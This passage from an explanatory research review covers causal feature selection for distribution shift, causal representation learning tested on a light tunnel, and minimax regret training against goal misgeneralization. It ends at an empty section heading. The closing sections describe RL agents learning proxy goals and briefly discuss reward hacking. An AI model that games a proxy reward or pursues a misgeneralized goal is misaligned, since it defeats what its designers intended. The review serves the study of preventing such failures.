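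Nastl and Hardt offer a more general reason to use all the features. If the domains are reweightings of one another, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one also does so in the others, and standard methods often come close to that classifier on tables with few columns. The same classifier remains best if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but it may not if they also depend on the label. In a group where 60% of labels are positive, counting every negative example twice reduces that share to 43%, so the best prediction changes from positive to negative.

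They also simulated data with known causes and varied the size of the shift. Using all the features gave the best accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features. In that case, using only the causal features was more accurate.

### Causal methods and causal discovery

Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, risk extrapolation and three other causally motivated methods on eight tasks. None ever beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal columns. In three of the tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on one of the causal selections of columns. IRM may have found a causal representation there, or it may just have predicted poorly, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

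Algorithms that look for causes in the data mostly returned none. The PC algorithm, which infers causal links from tests of statistical independence, returned causes in four of 14 tasks. For diabetes it returned high blood pressure, which is more plausibly an effect. A newer algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, returned birth in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

Invariant causal prediction selected features as causes in one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked in the previous week, neither of which is listed as causal or arguably causal. In four of the other tasks, it rejected every subset of columns it tried, finding none with a stable relation to the outcome. Some of these rejections may reflect small departures from the method's linear model,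 because tests on large samples can detect very slight differences. The income test, for instance, used 121,154 records.

### When the causes themselves shift

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the study had not tested the theory's claim. They took the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-column models and used plots from the original study to compare how much each column's relation to the outcome changed between domains. The relation changed most for many of the causal columns, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulty with seeing or thinking in the public health insurance task. It hardly changed for many non-causal columns.

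Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the columns were sorted wrongly or unrecorded variables influence both the columns and the outcome. If the plots compare the outcome given one column at a time, a third explanation is possible, because the theory guarantees stability only given all the direct causes together. For example, income given place of birth alone can change between regions because the age mix differs, even if age and place of birth are both true causes and no variables are missing.

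They also simulated a case in which causal selection wins, with data from

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf b^\top \mathbf r + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf r$ holds the non-causal ones, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 1, and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all the features did better when $s$ stayed at 1 in the test, and the causal model did better when $s$ was $-1$.

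The point at which they change places is easy to work out if $x$ and $\mathbf r$ are independent with mean zero. Let $B$ be the variance of $\mathbf b^\top \mathbf r$. With unlimited training data, the squared errors in the test are

$$1 + (1-s)^2 B \;\;\text{(all features)}, \qquad 1 + s^2 B \;\;\text{(causal feature only)}.$$

The causal model does better only if $s$ falls below one half, meaning the non-causal relationship loses more than half its strength. The example is also an odd test of causal selection because, read as a structural equation, it would make $\mathbf r$ a direct cause of $y$ as well. It demonstrates how using an unstable feature can harm predictions, whatever its causal role.

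This reply defends a theorem that Nastl and Hardt never disputed. They write that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. The two sides therefore agree on the main fact, and the reply weakens the practical case for causal selection. If experts can't tell from a column's meaning whether its relation to the outcome will last, they have to measure its stability, and they can then select columns by that measurement and ignore the causal labels.

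*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds the causes of a label without searching every subset of features, provided that the label follows from a list of conditions that must all hold. Like invariant causal prediction, it assumes that the environment may affect the features but never the label directly. The food-stamp task breaks this assumption because American states set different eligibility rules, so a household with the same characteristics may qualify in one state and not in another. No choice of household columns can therefore make the relationship stable.

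Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would expect this. Smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California, and such variation is common.

Their study covers ordinary tables from existing benchmarks, which may contain few of the shifts that make models relying on spurious features less accurate. They name pneumonia as a case where causal modelling might do better. Among patients treated in hospital, those with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could wrongly recommend treating patients with asthma at home. Selecting causal columns wouldn't prevent this mistake, since asthma does affect the risk of death. To avoid it, the model would have to represent the treatment and what happens without it.

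### Unrecorded common causes

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, also attribute the success of ordinary training to missing variables. They study hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome, and whose distribution differs between environments. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the feature inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downward. IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO produced much the same error.

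Adding summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean and spread, recovered the right direction. Adding a column with information about the confounder improved the predictions further. Reddy and colleagues infer that invariant relationships are not enough for a model facing such shifts, and that it also has to learn relationships specific to each environment, which IRM tries to exclude.

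In *When Shifts Happen*, slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, the same team (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) compared methods on the causal, arguably causal and full feature sets. Abbavaram Gowtham Reddy is the lead author of both works, and the slides cite the team's conference paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, for one theorem. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in per cent.

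| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did better with all the columns than with the causal ones alone, by between 2.7 and 7.1 points. The drop from in-domain accuracy was also smaller with the full set for the first four methods. With XGBoost it was 8.2 points, compared with 11.3 for the causal columns. (Risk extrapolation was more accurate out of domain than in it.)

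Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal columns than with the full set, Group DRO by 1.2 points. The slides give no error bars and don't name the datasets behind these figures, so such small differences may be noise. The gap between IRM and the ordinary neural network is much larger, with IRM more than eight points behind when both used all the columns.

### A few labelled examples from the new domain

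The training domains often don't determine which features are invariant. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a small labelled sample from the new domain would make causal knowledge more useful.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer and has to work for patients with different skin tones. Skin tone alters one symptom, and a doctor doesn't know whether it alters a second. If the second symptom is unaffected, it and the causes form an invariant set that predicts better than the causes alone. Otherwise, only the causes are safe to use. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two models, and labelled examples from the new patients are needed to choose between them.

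For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues proved how many examples this takes. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in squared error between the best candidate and the next best in the new domain, $|\mathcal I|$ the number of candidates and $n_Q$ the number of labelled examples from that domain. Their procedure can exploit the candidates if

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log |\mathcal I|}{n_Q},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. There must also be enough data from the original domain, and the inputs must not shift too far. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a gap of 0.01 calls for about 100 labelled examples. Simple cross-validation may need a gap of order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$, or about 10,000 examples.

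When the condition holds and one candidate is right for the new domain, the number of new examples needed grows with the number of features $d$ but no longer with $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the excess error one is willing to accept. Below the threshold, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the original domain. Choosing the worse candidate then adds little error, because the added error equals the gap between the two. Kostin and colleagues also showed that in linear causal models, large changes in the underlying mechanisms produce large gaps, so knowing the causes helps most when the new domain is very different from the old one.

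## Causal representation learning in a light tunnel

Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover causal variables from an image's pixels, since an image has no named columns from which to pick likely causes. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three CRL methods on an optical device whose causal variables they controlled. None of the methods reliably recovered all five variables, although a small network trained on the variables' true values predicted them from the images almost perfectly.

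### What recovering the variables would provide

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) argued for CRL by comparing what different kinds of model can predict. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, and a statistical model can use it as long as conditions stay the same. But it may wrongly predict that bringing in more storks would raise the birth rate. A causal model represents what happens when someone changes a variable, so it can predict the results of interventions too.

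For out-of-distribution prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues keep the usual worst-case objective but restrict it to environments that interventions on one underlying causal model can produce. They also expect a causal model to need fewer examples in a new environment, because only a few of its mechanisms should need relearning.

They leave open whether causal models can learn from data, marking it with a question mark in their comparison of model types. They also warn that the error can be arbitrarily large if the training environments don't cover all possible environments.

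### Why images alone are not enough

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) sets out the usual formal model. A few hidden causal variables $S = (S_1,\dots,S_n)$ generate an observation $X$ with many more components, such as the pixels of an image:

$$X = g(S).$$

The function $g$, called the mixing function, is injective, meaning that different values of the causal variables produce different observations, so no information about them is lost. The learner receives only $X$, not $g$ or $S$.

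The causal variables are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them, except for stated ambiguities. Most CRL theorems leave the order and scale of the variables open, because nothing in an image indicates which variable to list first or what units to use.

Without further information, the ambiguity is much worse than that. Suppose the hue and size of an object, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

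$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A second mixing function can convert them back to hue and size and then draw the object, which produces the same distribution of images. A learner could therefore settle on $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the hidden variables, and this choice could not be ruled out with any number of images. Yet changing $u_1$ alone changes both the hue and the size.

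Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one component of it. For any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one, but the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. One such scrambling converts each variable to a Gaussian, rotates the result as in the example, and converts back. The theorem covers only independent variables, but Locatello and his co-authors expected a similar result for dependent ones.

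The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since a method's built-in biases might happen to suit real images. To test this, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors.

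CRL methods therefore rely on additional information, such as interventions. If someone shifts the average hue by 2 and leaves size alone, only one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ changes, but $u_1$ and $u_2$ both shift by about 1.4. A learner that knows each intervention affects a single variable can then reject the scrambled version. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after a random intervention are enough, even if the learner doesn't know what the intervention changed. Other methods use several kinds of measurement of the same scene, or images taken over time.

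### The light tunnel

Researchers usually test new CRL methods on synthetic data they generate to fit the method's assumptions. Real images are a harder test, but nobody knows the true causal variables behind most of them. Gamella and colleagues avoided this problem by using a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera and several light sensors. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the polarizers' angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

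The tunnel fits the basic setup of CRL because these five inputs determine the images and sensor readings, apart from noise. The experimenters can also make the inputs depend on one another in any way they like. The physics is simple. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes, and the polarizers dim the light by a factor proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

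where the small constant $\beta_0$ represents light that leaks through even when the polarizers are at right angles.

This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so it stays the same if both polarizers turn together. The individual angles are visible only in a halo around the edge of the image, where light reflects off the polarizer frames. Gamella and colleagues revised their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, partly to clarify that the halo makes the mixing function injective.

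To confirm that the inputs can be recovered from the images, they trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs. On 500 new images it reached an $R^2$ of 0.976, explaining nearly all the variation in the inputs. They don't treat the network as a fair competitor for the CRL methods, which must work without such labels.

Real images also contain noise, because the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors are imperfect. Gamella and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment with a simulator that produces noise-free images and sensor readings from the same inputs. If a method worked on the simulated data and failed on the real data, the cause would have to be some difference between the two.

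### Learning from interventions

Contrastive CRL, which Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, learns by comparing data with and without interventions. It assumes that the hidden variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, that the mixing function is deterministic, and that the data include a separate intervention on each variable. Gamella and colleagues generated the five inputs to match these assumptions. They took 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 under each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one input.

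The method has to recover both the inputs and the graph of causal links between them. The mean correlation coefficient measures how well it recovers the inputs. It is the average correlation, ignoring signs, when each learned variable is matched to one true input in the way that makes the average highest, and a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on the simulated data but only 0.285 on the real data. If every pair had a correlation of 0.285, a straight-line fit would explain about 8% of the variation in each input, compared with 79% at 0.891.

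The structural Hamming distance counts the links that appear in either the learned graph or the true graph but not in both. A link that points the wrong way counts twice. The distance averaged 2.0 on the simulated data and 7.6 on the real data. Gamella and colleagues kept as many of the method's links as the true graph has, so each wrong link also means a missing one. The method therefore misplaced an average of one link on the simulated data and nearly four on the real data, where the five training runs also produced very different graphs. Someone who didn't know the true graph couldn't use this rule to decide how many links to keep.

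The method still performed poorly after tuning. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings, and the best average recovery score was 0.36. They concluded that the method is very sensitive to noise in the mixing process, perhaps because it has to detect small shifts in the hidden variables. Noise is the most likely explanation, but the two datasets also differ because the simulator smooths out fine details of the reflections.

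### Learning from several views

The multiview method, published by Yao and colleagues in 2024, uses sets of measurements, or views, that depend on different but overlapping sets of hidden variables. It trains an encoder network for each view to extract exactly the information that the views share. The hidden variables can have almost any smooth distribution, but each view must be an invertible function of the variables it depends on.

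Gamella and colleagues gave the method four views. The camera images depend on all five inputs. Readings of the lamp's current and the light near it depend only on the three colours, and the readings from each of the two angle sensors depend on one polarizer. Pairing the images with the lamp readings should therefore recover the colours, and pairing them with an angle sensor's readings should recover that angle. They also told the method which parts of the encodings should be shared, so it didn't have to learn this.

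The method recovered the colours fairly well, reaching an $R^2$ of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in a search over settings. This is surprising because different colour settings can produce similar lamp readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions.

The method failed to recover the angles, even though the angle sensors report them almost directly. When it paired the images with angle-sensor readings, the highest $R^2$ for either angle was about 0.43, and even that overstates how much the image encoder learned. Each score averages the results of the two encoders in a pair, and the sensor's encoder had learned to copy its reading. A perfect copy would bring the average to 0.5 even if the image encoder had learned nothing. When the method instead paired the images with the lamp readings, it should have left out the second polarizer's angle, but that angle scored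 higher, at about 0.6. The inputs in this experiment are correlated, so information about the colours also helps to predict the angle.

When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with the true angles as labels, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.993. The images therefore contained the information and the network could extract it, but it did not learn to do so from multiview training. They suggest that the colours are easier to find because an image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, but they stress that they formed this hypothesis after seeing the results.

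### Learning from sequences

CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from sequences of images. It assumes that each hidden variable depends only on the system's state one step earlier, and it receives a record of which variable someone intervened on at each step. Unlike contrastive CRL, it allows for noise in the observations.

Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of a process they designed for this test. The red light's brightness and the first polarizer's angle changed at random, while green's brightness moved towards red's and blue's moved towards green's. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, on average, the computer also set one randomly chosen input to a random value.

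CITRIS assigns a group of learned variables to each input. Gamella and colleagues measured how well each group predicted each input. Ideally, a group would have an $R^2$ of 1 for its own input and 0 for the others. The $R^2$ for matching inputs averaged 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, while the highest values for non-matching inputs averaged 0.620 and 0.636. The learned variables therefore contained some information about the inputs, but in the wrong groups. A network trained with labels reached an $R^2$ of 0.914 on the same task.

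The CITRIS paper used the true factors to choose among models during training. Gamella and colleagues considered this unrealistic and did not do it. IRM had the same kind of advantage on Colored MNIST, where the penalty weight was chosen using test data. For CITRIS, though, selecting models without the true factors probably made little difference, because Gamella and colleagues saw no sign in the scores they checked during training that they had passed over a better model.

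### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A CRL theorem typically states that, with unlimited data generated in a certain way, the best solution to a training objective recovers the causal variables. A method can therefore fail because the data break its assumptions or because training doesn't find the best solution. Contrastive CRL worked fairly well on the simulated data, so it probably failed on the real data because they broke its assumptions about the mixing function. The other two methods did about equally badly on both, and noise can't explain that. Gamella and colleagues think the cause is a mixture of wrong assumptions and failed training, but they couldn't separate the two.

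To rule out mistakes of their own, the researchers used the original code where they could, first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper, and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods. They didn't test every possible network design, and they acknowledge that a different design or more data might have helped the multiview method and CITRIS.

A computer program generated the inputs according to causal models that Gamella and colleagues had chosen to suit each CRL method, so the experiments can test whether a method works with a real mixing function, but not whether its assumptions about causal relationships hold in nature. Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure is informative, because a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complicated ones, whereas success in the tunnel wouldn't guarantee success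 elsewhere.

Failure in the light tunnel is also only limited evidence that a method would fail elsewhere. A system that is simple to a physicist can still be hard for a method that learns without labels. The polarizer angles affect the images only faintly and indirectly, so a method that misses them might still find the position of a large object in a photograph. Gamella and colleagues also tested only three methods, a small sample of the field, and could choose only from those whose code they could obtain.

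### Later work with the tunnel

Since then, no CRL method seems to have recovered all five inputs from the tunnel's images. Researchers still use the device, but mostly for tasks in which the variables are already defined. *CIDER-FM* (2026), for example, uses the same dataset to predict how red light affects one sensor, given the green and blue settings but not the polarizer angles.

Some methods struggle even when the variables are named. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) tested whether methods could find the direct causes of an infrared reading, which were the five inputs, among 11 measured variables. FAIR, a neural-network method that looks for invariant predictors, found none of them, possibly because it was difficult to train. The paper's own search methods did much better.

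Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, used the tunnel to study interventions on the label itself, a type of shift under which most invariance methods fail. The task was to predict from other measurements whether the green light was at a low, medium or high level. The range of green values that the experimenters allowed varied between environments, so the probability of each level given its causes also varied.

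Their method uses effects of the label that do stay stable. Suppose there are two labels, bright and dim, and a sensor whose average reading is 10 for bright and 4 for dim in every environment. If its average in a new environment is $m$, the share $p$ of bright cases satisfies

$$m = 10p + 4(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-4}{6}.$$

An average of 8.2 thus implies that 70% of the cases are bright, without anyone having to label them. Goddard and Xiang repeat this calculation at each value of certain other variables to get a prediction for each case. With three possible labels, the full method needs two stable effects instead of one.

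They trained on two of the three environments, tested on the third, and repeated this 1,000 times with different subsamples. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate in all three environments. An ordinary neural network and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% accuracy when the test environment had low or high green values, and about 25% when it had medium ones. The new method had an advantage because it uses unlabelled measurements from the test environment, which the other methods don't use. The experiment also starts with named variables, so it doesn't show that anyone can find such variables in images.

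The reported successes of CRL still come mainly from artificial images. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) reports recovering most of the relevant factors, such as position, rotation and hue, from computer-generated pictures of objects. *CausalVerse* (2025) presents more realistic simulations for testing CRL methods, and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also uses simulated scenes because the true causal factors are hard to obtain for real data.

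### Does recovery improve prediction elsewhere?

No one seems to have shown on real images that causal variables recovered in this way improve OOD prediction. Gamella and colleagues measured only recovery, which was so poor that there was little point in testing prediction. The earlier study by Locatello and colleagues looked for a practical benefit, though not specifically in OOD prediction, and found that models with better disentangled representations did not seem to need fewer examples to learn new tasks.

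*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* instead proposes using OOD accuracy to judge whether a representation is causal when the true variables are unknown. This could be a practical way to compare methods on real data if relying on spurious features lowers OOD accuracy on the dataset. But the approach assumes that causal representations predict better in new environments, so its results can't be evidence that they do.

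Even recovering the variables perfectly might not be enough, since restricting models to the likely causes never helped in Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks. A working CRL method would supply the variables, but someone would still have to decide which ones to use for prediction.

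## Minimax regret and agents that learn the wrong goal

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from levels in which the coin was always at the end, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when a few training levels contradict it. Suppose a mouse in a maze scores 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. Going to the corner is then a proxy for going to the cheese. A mouse that always goes to the corner fails in at most one maze in 1,000, so it loses at most 0.1% of the average return, and ordinary training, which maximizes that average, gains very little by correcting it. If the cheese can be anywhere after training, though, the mouse may miss it almost every time.

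*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used mazes like these to compare ordinary training with methods that look for the mazes an agent handles worst. These methods usually needed far fewer of the rare mazes to teach the intended goal, but the best results depended on knowing the highest possible score in each maze.

### Regret and the adversary

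A level is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in particular places. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of agent $\pi$ in level $\theta$, the agent's regret there is how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

$$G(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the agent whose largest regret is as small as possible:

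$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \; G(\pi,\theta).$$

The mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret in the 999 mazes where the cheese is there, and a regret of 1 in the one where it is elsewhere. The mouse's average regret is 0.001, but its maximum is 1. An adversary that picks mazes for high regret will therefore keep choosing ones with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

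The objective resembles group DRO, with levels in place of groups and regret in place of loss, but nobody has to label the levels in advance. Dennis and colleagues introduced this training method in 2020 under the name unsupervised environment design. Researchers have mostly used it to make agents learn faster and cope with harder levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether it also affects which goal an agent learns.

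A simpler adversary, which *COvolve* (2026) describes as a minimax adversary, would pick the levels with the lowest return. In some mazes, though, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every mouse scores 0 in such a maze, so this adversary would choose it, and the mouse would learn nothing from it. The regret there is also 0, because no other mouse could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not choose it over one with positive regret.

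Levels that are merely difficult cause a similar problem. If the best possible return in the hardest maze is 0.2, an agent that scores 0.2 in every maze has the highest possible worst-case return, even if it could score 0.9 in most of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested adversaries that minimize the agent's return. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes these adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the generator that puts the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

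### What the theorem guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some agent that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than a constant $C$ below the best possible. In a non-distinguishing level, every agent that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of separating levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after deployment, with returns between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds a perfect agent, so suppose it finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some agent that meets this standard pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ after deployment. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, an agent within 0.001 of the best training return could lose more than 0.5 per level after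 deployment. The proof does not show that training will find such an agent.

Their main theorem concerns an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Its return after deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent can observe everything about the level it is in;
- every level it will meet after training is among those the adversary can choose;
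- the adversary always finds the worst case;
- the reward used to compute regret is the true one.

The proof is short. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single agent could in principle act optimally in all of them, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including those it meets later. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

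This is close to saying that an agent that does well everywhere will do well after deployment. The theorem also uses the same $\varepsilon$ for objectives of very different difficulty. An agent can be within 0.001 of the best average and still fail completely in one level in 1,000, but it can't fail badly in any level if it is within 0.001 of the lowest worst-case regret. So the theorem gives a suitable target for training but doesn't show that training can reach it.

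The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the mouse has to choose between two doors without knowing which one leads to the cheese, and can't go back. The best it can do against both possibilities is to choose at random, which leaves an expected regret of 0.5. If the same mouse finds the cheese only half the time in a fully visible maze, its regret there is also 0.5, so improving in that maze would not lower its maximum regret.

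In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identified the same obstacle in training. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible bound on its regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues', which then reduces regret in the remaining levels, could address this weakness.

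### Three kinds of maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues adapted three tasks from Langosco and colleagues for their experiments. Each task takes place on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls.

- **Cheese in the corner** is the task described above. In separating levels, the cheese can be anywhere.
- **Cheese on a dish** rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, which lies on a dish in ordinary levels and usually apart from it in separating ones. Reaching either object ends the episode.
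- **Keys and chests** rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys early is a good strategy. Most separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on levels from the separating generator. Ordinary training was domain randomization, which keeps drawing new levels from a fixed mix.

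They compared it with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels, trains the agent on them, and replaces low-regret levels when it samples ones with higher regret. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could vary a separating level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

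Both methods need to estimate regret. One estimator subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return achieved on that level during training. The other subtracts it from the true maximum, which a graph algorithm calculates from the maze's layout. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the exact calculation to simulate a better estimator than is currently available for most tasks.

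The table shows how common separating levels had to be for the agents to learn the intended goal.

| Task | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 1% was enough for every version, and less for some |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Less than 1% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Less than 10% with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

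ACCEL with exact regret learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every positive share tested. In the two cheese tasks, the paper's settings imply that the generator produced about 1.6 million levels during training, so at a share of 1 in 100,000, about 16 came from the separating generator. ACCEL could find these levels and train repeatedly on variations of them, whereas ordinary training would usually use each one once.

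Failure in these tests doesn't seem to reflect a general lack of skill. Agents that did badly on the separating levels still did well on ordinary ones. In the cheese tasks they reached the corner or the dish, and in keys and chests they carried more keys than they could use.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because it had to try levels before choosing them. Extra time helped ordinary training only slightly in the dish task. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the agent gradually learned to go to the cheese when ordinary training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were still less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

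The 1% and 10% thresholds depend on the setup. In CoinRun, a share of 2% was enough to make a large difference. In the dish task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately made the dish easier to learn about than the cheese by representing its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When they represented both once, every method was fairly robust even when separating levels were rare.

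The kind of variation matters as well as its frequency. Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese in separating levels to such a region, the regret-based methods sometimes still produced agents that could find it outside the region, while ordinary training did not.

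### When the adversary misses the worst levels

The keys-and-chests environment exposed a weakness in estimating regret from experience. Suppose a level offers a return of nearly 3 for opening all its chests quickly, but the agent spends time collecting keys and has never scored more than 1. If it scores 1 again, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is almost 2. The adversary may then discard the level, even though training on it would correct the agent.

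A lucky high score would reveal the mistake, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this is unlikely when a level has few chests. They suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom became a disadvantage because misleading estimates could lead it further astray than prioritized replay.

Exact regret can rarely be calculated outside small puzzles. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that the calculation requires the optimal agent, which training is meant to produce, so practical methods use substitutes. One is learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may not correct a wrong goal. If an agent always goes to the corner and never finds the cheese in a particular maze, its success rate there is zero, so learnability gives that maze the same low priority as an unsolvable one.

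*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret. It also describes the ideal outcome of the game between agent and adversary. If the rewards meet certain conditions and neither side can improve by changing its own strategy, the agent must be able to solve every solvable level. The maze experiments show how far practical training can be from that equilibrium.

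Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 mazes that were identical except for the position of the cheese. Agents trained with more advanced methods generally coped with more positions, but some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular places. An average return over random mazes would hide such failures.

### What the designer has to supply

Regret-based training doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance or label the levels that distinguish it from the true goal. But the adversary can only choose levels its generator can produce. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed distinguishing levels from the training mix, the methods in their main comparison failed. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese still succeeded, because it could create the missing levels.

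It is easy to let a program move the cheese in a maze with a known layout. For a more complicated task, the designer has to provide a simulator that can vary whatever distinguishes the intended goal from its proxies, and may not know what that is. A broad simulator may vary it by chance, but if the simulator can only put the cheese in the corner, no adversary can create a maze that separates the two.

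The designer also has to supply a reward that remains correct in the unusual levels. In the maze, the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. Regret-based training could then make the problem worse. If the reward function mistakenly rewards the mouse for touching a wall in certain mazes, a mouse that goes straight to the cheese has high measured regret there, and the adversary will select those mazes until the mouse learns to touch the wall.

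*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* classes that kind of failure as reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct throughout. Minimax regret addresses goal misgeneralization only if the designer has already avoided reward hacking, which is harder when the reward comes from human preferences than when a program can check whether the agent reached the cheese.

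### Keeping more than one goal in play

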